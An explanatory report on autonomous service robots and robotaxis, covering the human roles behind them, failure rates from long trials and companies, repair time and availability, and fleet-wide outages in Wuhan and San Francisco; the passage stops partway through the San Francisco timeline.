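# Autonomous service robots without human oversight: failures, safety and data rules, and the case for keeping people involved

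## What is an autonomous service robot, and which humans still stand behind it?

A service robot is a robot that does useful work for people, or for other equipment, outside industrial automation. The most common ones vacuum floors at home. Others carry plates from a restaurant kitchen to the tables, take medicines around a hospital, bring towels to hotel rooms, deliver groceries along the pavement or greet visitors in a lobby. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver in the car, are also service robots. Sony's robot dog Aibo appeared in the late 1990s and the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Restaurant delivery robots followed in China in the mid-2010s and spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when businesses wanted less contact between staff and customers.

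Many of these robots now work with nobody beside them, which saves wages. But when a robot breaks down, gets stuck or loses its connection, there may be no one nearby to finish the job. How serious this is depends on how much the robot can do without a person and how much the business can still do without the robot, which people often confuse.

### What counts as a service robot

ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what its sensors detect, without a person stepping in. A service robot performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use.

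ISO's vocabulary sets no minimum "degree" of autonomy, but suggests judging it by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. The *service robots* page of the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, describes a range from partial autonomy, where people interact with the robot, to full autonomy, with no active human intervention. However, ISO classes a manipulator that a person operates from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, because it lacks some of a robot's characteristics.

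Medical robots are a separate category. The definition excludes surgical robots because they are medical electrical equipment, but it normally covers machines that only carry drugs from the pharmacy to a ward.

Robotaxis count as service robots because ISO lists "person transportation" among the professional tasks of service robots. They are unusual in that they move at traffic speed on public roads, where a sudden stop can cause a collision or hold up an ambulance. A restaurant robot, by comparison, moves at about walking pace over floors that its owner controls, and if it stops suddenly it blocks an aisle.

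Robotaxi companies in the United States must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The Los Angeles Times used these reports in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) to show that crashes involving Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tripled in the county in 2025. About 80% of the crashes there in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo's own figures show fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. California also collects reports of "stoppage events", in which a driverless vehicle stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Hotel and restaurant robots have no comparable public register, so most of what we know about fleet-wide failures comes from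 cars.

### One delivery, from order to hand-over

Suppose a nurse on a fourth-floor ward orders an antibiotic from the pharmacy in the basement. Diligent Robotics sells a hospital robot called Moxi for such errands. Its arm can operate lifts and doors. The sequence below is typical of indoor delivery robots in general, and its terms come from ISO (2025), a draft revision of the vocabulary.

A pharmacist puts the medicine in the robot's drawer and enters the destination. The software, not a person, then chooses the route. It also does the task planning, which means breaking the job into smaller tasks and movements: go to the lift, ride to the fourth floor, travel to the nurses' station and wait there.

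To follow the route, the robot must work out its position and orientation on a stored map. This step, called localization, matches what the robot's cameras or laser scanners detect against landmarks such as corners and door frames. Between landmarks, the robot can use dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its last known position and how far its wheels have turned since. Small errors in this estimate add up, so the robot soon needs another landmark.

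Navigation combines localization and path planning to set the robot's direction of travel from moment to moment, which keeps changing because of obstacles. ISO defines an obstacle as anything, still or moving, that obstructs the intended movement, including steps and holes in the floor. Juan Higueros, a co-founder of the restaurant-robot maker Bear Robotics, told Communications of the ACM that the company's software detects people, wheelchairs and even diaper bags and steers the robots around them. If somebody steps out too close, the robot can make a protective stop, in which it stops moving but keeps its place in the program so that it can restart easily.

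At the ward, the nurse opens the drawer and takes the medicine. People handle the delivery at both ends, and the robot works alone, or nearly alone, in between. According to Communications of the ACM, service robots must often offload part of their computing to the cloud or a nearby server. A robot that relies on this can lose some of its abilities when it loses its connection, which is one way a single outage can affect a whole fleet.

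Now suppose that someone has left a bed across the corridor and the robot cannot find a way around it. The robot should then enter a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, for when it cannot continue its task. The term comes from automated driving, where choosing a place to stop can be hard. The robot can probably stop beside the bed without causing harm, but not in front of a fire door.

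A robot's operational design domain, another term from automated driving, is the set of places, weather and other conditions its designers built it for. The hospital robot's domain might include dry, level, mapped corridors with lifts it can operate, but exclude the car park. ISO's nearest equivalent, "normal operating conditions", is the range of conditions in which the manufacturer expects the robot to perform as specified. Examples include temperature, humidity and an unstable electricity supply.

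The domain differs from the area where a company offers its service, which depends on permission at least as much as on engineering. Waymo's passengers in Los Angeles, for example, cannot yet ride to or from the international airport, and the company is still in talks with airport officials.

### Where people come in

Once the robot has stopped at the bed, several people might deal with it. Their jobs are easy to confuse because companies and reporters use the same words for different ones.

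| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | What controls the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | In the building or depot | Load, unload, charge and clean the robot; move the bed | The robot |
| Remote assistance | At a distant desk | Gives advice or confirms a choice, such as taking another corridor | The robot |
| Remote driving, or teleoperation | At a distant desk | Steers the robot past the bed | The distant person |
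| Field recovery | Travelling to the robot | Restarts, moves or removes it | The person on the spot |
| Customer support | On the telephone or in an app | Tells the nurse about the delay and arranges another delivery | The robot, if it can move |

People blur the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving more often than any other. ISO's draft defines teleoperation as a human's real-time control of a robot's motion from a remote site. By that definition, someone who tells a robot that the left-hand corridor is clear is not teleoperating it, because the robot still steers and brakes itself. The draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person and a program act together. For example, the person may override the program's steering, or the program may override the person to avoid a collision. Remote assistance and remote driving both need a working connection and someone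 free to respond.

"Operator" also has more than one meaning. ISO uses it for the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot. News reports and the companies more often use it for the business that runs the service, and that is how it is used from here on.

Engineers and lawyers also sort these arrangements by who acts first. With a human in the loop, the robot waits for a person's decision before it acts, either always or in set situations. An example is a pavement delivery robot that stops at every road crossing until a remote employee approves the move. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. China's robotaxis come close to this, having replaced the safety operators in the car with remote cloud monitoring, according to City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* (2026). A robot vacuum cleaner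 working in an empty flat has no human supervising it, and its owner learns of a failure when they come home to a dirty floor.

A robot can switch between these arrangements during a single trip. A self-driving car that a person monitors remotely has a human on the loop. If the car stops at a closed street and needs a person's confirmation before turning round, it has a human in the loop until the person replies.

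### What "fully autonomous" leaves out

Companies sell robots as "fully autonomous" or "fully driverless" while employing people in several of these roles. In the Chinese case, the person left the car and labour costs fell, but somebody still watches remotely. Waymo likewise said it was borrowing another $5 billion to expand its "fully autonomous" ride-hailing service, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, pointed out that the expansion will require teleoperators as well as vehicles. People use "teleoperator" both for someone who advises a vehicle and for someone who controls it directly, so we cannot tell from the term alone what these helpers do.

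Robotaxis also need people for physical work. In Nashville, Lyft maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars, and it opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October 2026. Lyft earns a fee for each Waymo car that is available for service, in addition to its income from bookings, as Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. It earns no fee for a car that sits in the depot, so it has a reason to get cars back on the road quickly.

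In Dubai the work is split among even more companies. Baidu (2026), the Chinese technology company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announced in August that riders there could get a "fully driverless" car through the Uber app, either by choosing "Autonomous" or by being matched with one on an ordinary booking. A third company, New Horizon Luxury Transport, operates the fleet, so a passenger in a stranded car might not know which of the three to call.

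Mileage figures need the same care. In that announcement, Baidu reported more than 350 million autonomous kilometres for Apollo Go, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless. The software drove the remaining 110 million or so, presumably with a safety operator on board.

The label "autonomous" can still be accurate. ISO's draft describes autonomous mode as one in which the robot accomplishes its mission "without direct human intervention", and notes that a mobile robot may also have means of remote control. A robot that completes 99 deliveries alone and needs help with the hundredth was autonomous for 99 of them. But the label describes normal operation, so a buyer who wants to know what happens when something goes wrong has to ask who responds when the robot calls for help, and how soon.

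Humanoid robots, by contrast, often need a person to teleoperate them even on a normal day, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Some of them may be closer to ISO's "robotic device" than their appearance suggests.

### How many there are

The same release gives the newest worldwide sales figures. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of these, or 47%. Hospitality robots came second, and most of them were for guidance, information and telepresence (a screen and camera on wheels that a distant person can talk through). Professional cleaning robots came third. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids. Consumer robot sales were far higher, at almost 34.2 million.

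These figures cover one year's sales, so they do not show how many robots are in use. They also come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year. The federation does not scale the figures up to the whole industry, so the true totals are likely to be higher.

There are far fewer robotaxis. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo serves 15 US cities. Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, had 2,768 vehicles on September 30 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

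Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi operator, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that it covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities. Tesla had 1,302 robotaxis on the Texas state register on November 10, according to the car-news site AutoSpies, though a registered car does not necessarily carry passengers without a driver.

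### When a service depends on its robots

A service depends on its robots when the operator has removed the staff, skills or equipment that could do the job when the robots cannot. The robots' degree of autonomy does not determine this dependence. A restaurant with no other way to carry trays depends heavily on its robot, even if the robot is clumsy and needs constant remote help, while a fully staffed restaurant depends little on even a very capable one.

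Bear Robotics' Servi+ can be used to assist waiters or to replace them. It costs a restaurant about $1,000 a month, which Communications of the ACM equates to a wage of about $2.75 an hour. Higueros says that the aim is to assist people, and that waiters who carry fewer dishes have more time for their guests. If the robot breaks down while those waiters are there, service is slower that evening. If the owner has let half of them go to save on wages, the same fault leaves food in the kitchen.

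Staff can lose the skills needed to take over from a robot even if they keep their jobs. Hospital employees who have not run a medicine round for two years may no longer know the routes or the paperwork. In the United States, most suppliers of professional service robots now offer them mainly as a service, for a recurring charge, and a customer who has never owned or repaired the robot may have nobody who can restart it. Equipment can disappear less noticeably, as when a hospital gives away its trolleys or a robotaxi company orders cars without steering wheels, which a recovery crew cannot simply drive away.

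By contrast, the Henn-na Hotel in Japan got rid of half its robots in 2019 because of practical problems and repair costs. A hotel can do that only if people can take over the robots' work or the work was never essential, and in either case the hotel didn't depend much on those robots.

The assessment should also consider how long a person would take to arrive. An operator may keep a porter on call and still depend on its robots for anything that cannot wait for the porter. A hotel guest can wait an hour for a toothbrush, but a patient who is due an antibiotic may not be able to wait that long.

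## How often do single robots fail, and what does a failure cost the service?

Failure rates for service robots vary with the robot, its task and what researchers count as a failure. In trials in universities, offices and a care home between 2011 and 2019, some robots needed a person's help every few hours, while one stationary robot ran for more than three months without a repair. Companies now report much lower rates, but some of these leave out problems that remote staff solved. The effect on the service often depends most on how soon somebody can get the robot working again.

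### What goes wrong

*Expect the Unexpected* (2021), an article on handling robot failures, defines a failure as behaviour or service that falls short of what is normal or correct. By this definition, a robot can fail even if none of its parts is broken.

TritonBot, a robot receptionist and tour guide at the University of California San Diego, recognized visitors' faces, talked with them and led them round the building. It had nearly every kind of failure. *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) describes its problems and how the developers dealt with them.

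| Kind of failure | What happened to TritonBot | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The laser scanner stopped sending data | Switched the whole robot off and on again |
| Software | The program that controlled its behaviour lost contact with a logging service and stalled | Restarted the affected programs |
| Localization | It mistook its position and set off in the wrong direction during a tour | Often nothing, because it found its position again; sometimes entered the position by hand |
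| Perception | It took a distant clock face for a human face and tried to talk to it | Added a check for legs near the robot |
| Network | It lost its Wi-Fi connection about once every three days | Wrote a script that checked the connection every minute and reset it |
| Interaction with people | A visitor answered "Yes" to "May I ask what is your name?", and the robot called the visitor "Yes" | Reworked the dialogue |
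| Interference by people | Somebody, probably a stranger, muted the microphone | Switched it on again a day later |

Wang's log for autumn 2019 has 46 entries, a few of them for routine adjustments. Fourteen record the same software fault, lost contact with the logging service. In ten, people had interfered, or probably had interfered, with the robot, for example by turning its head or pressing its emergency stop. Most fixes were simple, such as restarting a program or recharging a battery, but somebody had to notice the problem and know what to do.

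Some failures are harder to notice than a robot stopped in the middle of a corridor. TritonBot stood in the hallway for a whole day with its microphone muted, appearing to work but unable to hear anyone's answers.

Robots can also stop for very different reasons that someone watching them on a map could not tell apart. The CoBots, office robots at Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes stopped in bright sunlight because their sensors detected obstacles that did not exist. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that someone in the building once blocked a CoBot's way with cardboard boxes. The researchers later made the robots drive more slowly past that person's office to reduce the noise.

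People interfere with commercial robots too. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a drunk wedding guest put a hotel's delivery robot in the lift and took it to his room to show his friends. A remote worker noticed strange error codes, looked through the robot's camera and told the hotel staff where to collect it. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe seeing passers-by in Seoul fiddle with the antennas of pavement delivery robots and open their food compartments.

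### What the long trials found

The longest trials of indoor robots are old, and today's robots have better sensors and software. But the trials are still useful because the researchers published failures as well as successes.

Four CoBot robots carried objects and escorted visitors from 2011 to 2014, mostly at Carnegie Mellon. They covered 1,006 km in 1,279.5 hours over 3,199 runs. To test localization, Biswas and Veloso counted how often a person had to correct a robot's estimate of its position. People made 222 corrections, about one for every six hours of running, all of them in 196 of the runs. The other 3,003 runs needed none. A new localization program raised the average distance between corrections from 4.79 km to 8.13 km.

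More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre of a run, largely because a person had entered the starting position inaccurately. Some of these robot failures therefore began as human mistakes. But the count excludes all other help. The CoBots had no arms and needed people to handle objects and press buttons. One emailed the research group after waiting more than five minutes for help at the lifts.

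The STRANDS project tried to keep a robot running for weeks at a time, including recharging. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes two deployments at a security company's office in England and two at an elderly care facility in Vienna. Over 104 days, the robots covered 116 km in 43 continuous runs that averaged about 58 hours. The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

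A run ended only if the robot could not recover or an expert had to step in without the robot asking. Help from passers-by did not end a run. In the two 2015 trials, the robots recovered from navigation trouble 900 times in about 68 km, or once every 75 metres. In 177 of those cases, nearly three a day, the robot had bumped into something, which cut off its drive, and it had to ask somebody nearby to push it clear. A robot can therefore run for weeks without an engineer but still need frequent help from passers-by.

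Hawes and colleagues also recorded what ended the seven runs of 2015. Two stopped because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of faults in other software or hardware, such as USB drivers and power cables. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

Wang gives TritonBot a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 57 hours, probably counting nights and weekends as well as running hours. The robot worked for 195 hours over 44 days in the autumn of 2019, so one failure every 57 running hours would make only three or four. But the log has 14 entries for the stalled program alone, or one every 14 running hours. The log spans 74 days, and one failure every 57 hours over that whole period makes about 31, which fits the log much better.

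The 58 hours from STRANDS and the 57 hours from TritonBot are different measurements, and neither is comparable with the CoBots' six. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review, recommends that teams log errors from the start, including failed dockings, dropped connections and the time each recovery takes. Short trials rarely show how reliable a robot is or how much maintenance it needs.

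### What companies and researchers report now

The most specific commercial figures come from Serve Robotics, which had more than 2,000 pavement delivery robots in the United States at the end of 2025. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces parts of the company's earlier filings to investors. By Serve's own count, as of January 2024, fewer than one in 500 deliveries needed physical help, for example because the robot's battery was too low to get home. Serve also estimated that its robots fail to complete fewer than one in 1,000 orders, compared with at least five in 1,000 for human couriers.

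Those rates describe robots and people working together. Serve estimated at the time that its robots could navigate "over 80%" of their environment autonomously. Remote supervisors, each watching up to four moving robots, helped with the rest, such as crossings and blocked paths. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, still described this arrangement. The company's chief executive claimed "near-perfect reliability" for that year (Serve Robotics, 2026), which is a slogan rather than a failure rate.

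Even a low failure rate means many recoveries in a large fleet. If the 2024 rate still held, a robot making 25 deliveries a day, about as many as Serve thought possible, would need a field recovery at most once every 20 days. If all 2,000 robots were that busy, people would have to go out to recover robots up to 100 times a day.

Kim and colleagues also tested seven navigation programs without human help, running each through 100 food deliveries in a computer simulation of a pavement delivery robot. Depending on the program, between 9% and 36% of the runs ended with the robot tipped over or hit so hard that a person would have to recover it. The program with the 9% rate hardly moved, and 91% of its deliveries ran out of time. The most successful program delivered 70% of its orders on time and unspoiled, but needed physical help in 20% of its runs. These results suggest that a good navigation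 program would not be enough by itself to reach one in 500, though they don't disprove Serve's figures, because Serve uses other software and has remote supervisors.

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) assumes a success rate of 98% per mission and an average recovery time of 12 minutes in its simulation. These figures are not measurements from working robots. The study also tests success rates from 95% to 99.5%. On average, a robot that runs 40 missions a day would fail twice a day at the lowest rate and once every five days at the highest.

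Handling objects is harder for robots than carrying them. *ORB* (2025) describes a robot that fetches and restocks operating-room supplies. The robot failed in 3 of 40 navigation tests, but in 12 of 80 tests of planning its movements and 7 of 40 tests of finding the right object, mostly because it overlooked the object or the marker that identified it. A delivery robot that only drives to the ward avoids many of these problems because a nurse takes the medicine out.

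Around 2019, Cognicept Systems, a Singapore company whose staff remotely guided stuck robots, expected to cut failure rates from about 25% "in some cases" to 1%. Communications of the ACM reported this as a "bold expectation", and it should not be treated as a result. Cognicept's chief executive, Michael Sayre, also said that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one remote worker fully occupied. The 25% failure rate and this staffing figure can hardly describe the same robots. If 300 robots each made ten trips a day and failed on a quarter of them, they would need help 750 times a day, or more than once a minute over a 12-hour shift.

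Outsiders have little information to check such claims against. *Expect the Unexpected* noted in 2021 that it was hard to find out what kinds of failures robots have and how to resolve them, because companies cared more about seeming perfect. A restaurant or cleaning firm choosing a robot should ask the supplier how many failures it has per 1,000 trips or hours, and whether that count includes times when remote staff or the buyer's own employees stepped in.

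### Why repair time matters so much

Availability is the share of time in which a robot is ready to work. It depends on how long the robot runs between failures and how long each repair takes:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average repair time)

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot fails once every 50 hours of running. If a porter can restart it in five minutes, its availability is 50 / (50 + 0.083), or 99.8%. If the hospital has to wait four hours for a technician, availability falls to 50 / (50 + 4), or 92.6%, even with the same failure rate.

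To reach 99.8% with four-hour repairs, the robot would have to run for 2,400 hours between failures, 48 times as long as before. It may be much easier to have somebody nearby who knows how to restart the robot than to make one that runs that long.

If the hospital has 20 of these robots and runs each one for 12 hours a day, they run for a total of 240 hours a day and fail about five times. If each repair takes five minutes, staff spend less than half an hour a day on repairs. If each takes four hours, one or two robots are out of service at any moment, on average.

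The same calculation for TritonBot, with Wang's figures, shows how much the repair time can outweigh the failure rate:

| TritonBot trial | MTBF | Average repair time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, giving tours | 56.1 hours | 5.9 hours | 90.5% |
| Summer 2019, standing still | 952 hours | 545 hours | 63.6% |
| Autumn 2019, giving tours | 57.0 hours | 3.6 hours | 94.1% |

The robot was hardly more reliable in the second trial with tours than in the first, but Wang and the other developers repaired it faster. In the summer trial it stayed in one place, offered trivia questions and failed far less often. But its computer broke down on July 17 and nobody reset it until August 8, so it had the worst availability of any trial. A similar robot, BoxBot, also stayed in one place that summer and operated for 102 days without a repair.

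Repair time includes the time before anyone notices the failure and the time spent travelling to the robot. Remote access can shorten both. *Sobi* (2021) describes an office robot that patrolled one floor during working hours, and its supervisors solved every problem remotely except one failed attempt to dock. Remote access requires a working connection, however. *Robotic Reliability Engineering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that TritonBot's developers could not reach its computer when its network was down.

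Availability is also an average, so it does not show when failures happen. A restaurant loses little if its robot breaks down at closing time and a technician repairs it by morning, but an equally long repair that starts before dinner leaves the waiters to carry every plate. The formula also treats each robot separately, so it does not account for a single fault that stops them all.

### Who does the extra work

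The Henn-na Hotel in Japan, a well-known example of robots creating extra work for people, withdrew half its robots in 2019. It opened in 2015 with about 80 robots and later had 243. Its owner had wanted robots to make up 90% of the staff, according to Gizmodo.

Many of the robots were in working order but could not do the job. The front-desk robots could not answer basic questions. The two luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of more than 100 rooms and got stuck when they tried to pass each other, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Humans 1, Robots 0*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Each room had a doll-shaped voice assistant instead of a telephone. One guest's snoring repeatedly triggered the assistant, which woke him by asking him to repeat his request.

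Guests kept calling the hotel's employees to deal with the robots, and the hotel had to increase staff overtime, according to The Real Deal (2019). The guests lost sleep, help with their luggage and an easy way to ask a question. The owner concluded that in some places robots "aren't needed—or just annoy people". A figure for mean time between failures (MTBF) would not have reflected most of these problems, because a luggage robot that cannot reach a room may never register a fault.

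A hospital robot can also cause trouble without breaking down. Taylor and colleagues built a robotic crash cart, a trolley that brings emergency equipment to a patient, and tested it in emergency rooms. According to *RFM-HRI* (2026), its failures included problems with communication, timing and coordination with the medical team. If such a cart arrives late, or stops where a doctor needs to stand, a nurse has to move it or fetch the supplies. This delays the patient's care and keeps the nurse from other work.

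The STRANDS robot in Vienna had a less urgent job. It guided visitors, showed residents the date and the menu, and accompanied walking therapy. In 2014 it ran for an average of 28 hours before it failed or an expert had to step in. By 2015 the average was about five and a half days. When it failed, a resident might miss some information or the robot's company on a walk, but staff could provide both. When it got stuck, though, it asked people nearby to push it free, and they could be busy care workers or residents with severe dementia.

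When delivery robots fail on pavements, some of the work of dealing with it falls on people who never ordered anything. In March 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago swerved into a bus shelter and smashed its glass. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes a Coco Robotics robot doing the same in another neighbourhood a day later, reportedly while making a delivery. Coco sent a team to collect its robot and clean up. It said it would pay for the repair and that this was its first such collision in more than a million miles. Serve said its crew had also cleared the glass, but the person who posted a video of the Serve crash said a worker had collected the robot and left the debris, according to Newsbeast's *Ρομπότ διανομής έπεσε σε γυάλινη στάση λεωφορείου στο Σικάγο*.

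Coco's customer presumably got a late meal or none, and bus passengers lost their shelter. Such a failure costs the company a lot compared with what it earns from a delivery. Kim and colleagues use a delivery fee of $3.49 and put the food in an average order at $31.93, so refunding one spoiled meal uses up the fees from nine deliveries.

Sending someone out is also expensive. If each field recovery takes an hour of work at $24, the wage Kim and colleagues use for remote staff, Serve's claimed maximum of one recovery in 500 deliveries adds about five cents to the cost of each delivery. A rate of one in five, that of the most successful program in the simulation, adds $4.80, which is more than the whole fee. A pavement delivery business therefore depends on keeping such failures very rare.

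People also do unpaid or hidden work when nothing has gone wrong. At one of the two sites in Seoul, an employee moved each meal from an indoor robot to an outdoor one, and an employee watched the outdoor robots from a distance. Cheon and Shin found that pedestrians on the pavement consistently had to make way for the robots, prompted by a car horn or a recorded voice. The robots rarely moved aside first. Making way takes each pedestrian only a moment, but it can be harder for someone who uses a wheelchair or cannot see the robot.

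In late August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking another Chicago pavement. The company told reporters that a "deployment error" had made several robots change their routes at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Moving a whole group of stuck robots takes more people at the same time than moving one, which a single employee can do.

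## How can one fault stop a whole fleet?

If many robots depend on the same cloud service, map, power supply or team of remote helpers, a single fault or outside event can stop them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The two best-documented cases involve robotaxis. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 cars of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road on the evening of March 31, 2026. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during a power cut on December 20, 2025, some because the car was waiting for a person to answer a question.

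### Why averages hide the danger

Suppose an operator has 1,000 robots, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being out of action at any given moment. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so a breakdown in one robot does not make a breakdown in another more likely. On average, one robot is out of action at a time. The chance that ten or more are out together is about one in nine million. For 100 or more, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, so no operator would ever see it happen.

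If every robot also needs a cloud service that fails for one hour a year (an invented figure), all 1,000 robots stop during that hour. The average number out of action over the year rises only from 1 to about 1.1, because the outage is so short. But a halt of 100 robots or more, which was practically impossible before, now happens once a year.

An operator that tracks only average availability would hardly notice the change, but its recovery crew would. If reaching and restarting a robot takes 15 minutes, restarting 1,000 takes 250 hours of work.

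Besides a cloud service, robots may share a map, a charging depot and a mobile network, and receive the same software update on the same night. They also run the same program, so they tend to react in the same way to the same event, even if they never exchange data. When a traffic light goes dark, some human drivers hesitate, some wave others through and some turn off into a side street. A thousand robots running one program are likely to make the same choice, and if that choice is to stop and ask for help, human helpers will receive all the requests at once.

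The fault that stops a robot can also disable its backup. If a robot loses its network connection, it may stop, and the remote assistant who would normally get it moving again cannot reach it. Spare robots do not help much either, because they need the same network.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. Early the next morning, the police announced that multiple cars had stopped in the middle of the road, probably because of a system failure. They said that passengers had got out safely, that nobody was hurt and that the investigation was continuing.

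The number of cars that stopped is less certain. Firstpost, which carried a Reuters report, attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. A later Chinese article, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100. Reports also disagree on the local fleet's size. *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* (Singh) puts it at more than 1,000 driverless cars, while the Los Angeles Times says hundreds. If the fleet had about 1,000 cars, roughly a tenth of them stopped in the road.

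For passengers, being unable to reach help was almost as bad as being stranded. Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, Wang (2026) reported for Jiemian News in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered, and the app still showed the trip as under way. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system finally responded, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the door but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

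Some passengers reached help more easily than others. One passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and the screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and got out with the promise of a refund, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another told reporters that the system hung up on several SOS calls and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach the official hotline, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some people called the police instead. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, though the police reported no injuries.

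Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that so many cars had stopped together probably because their link to Baidu's central systems broke down, and that a fault in the driving software was less likely. TechNode (2026) cited analysts who suspected that a problem with either the cloud connection or the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". By July, ifeng was reporting as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, entered a minimal risk condition and stopped where they were.

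The lost connection is a plausible explanation because it would account for the timing, the "network issue" message, and why remote staff could not tell the cars to pull over. But the police said only that they suspected a system failure, which could mean many things. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish the findings of its investigation. As of July 23, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu had still not done so by September 5, according to FintecDaily.

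Early reports also conflicted about when the service resumed. Apollo Go's customer service first told Jiemian News that operations had resumed, but on April 1 it confirmed that it had suspended the service citywide. In early July, residents began to see the cars on the road again, some with safety drivers. By August 3, passengers could book rides in three districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. A month later, users in the development zone were completing trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car, and the service still avoided the busy centre.

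A fault that stranded people for up to two hours took away most of the service for four months. FintecDaily reports a peak average of 20 trips a day for each Apollo Go car. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would have made about 2.4 million trips in the four months, which is an upper limit because ordinary days are quieter. The cars that stopped on March 31 can have missed only a small fraction of that many trips that evening. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits while it reviewed the industry, which affected companies that had nothing to do with the fault.

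### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

The San Francisco case is easier to reconstruct because Waymo and the city both filed accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency replied jointly with the fire, police and emergency management departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

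A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But a car sometimes asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction until somebody answers. This puts a human in the loop, and on a normal day the answer usually comes promptly.

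| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | First fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic; firefighters have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
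| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call the hotline about the ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo that is blocking a fire crew's way to a second fire; one is still on hold at 5:53 pm | SFMTA |
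| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its passenger service; city staff call again about the ambulance | Waymo; SFMTA |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of blocked streets than at any other time | SFMTA |
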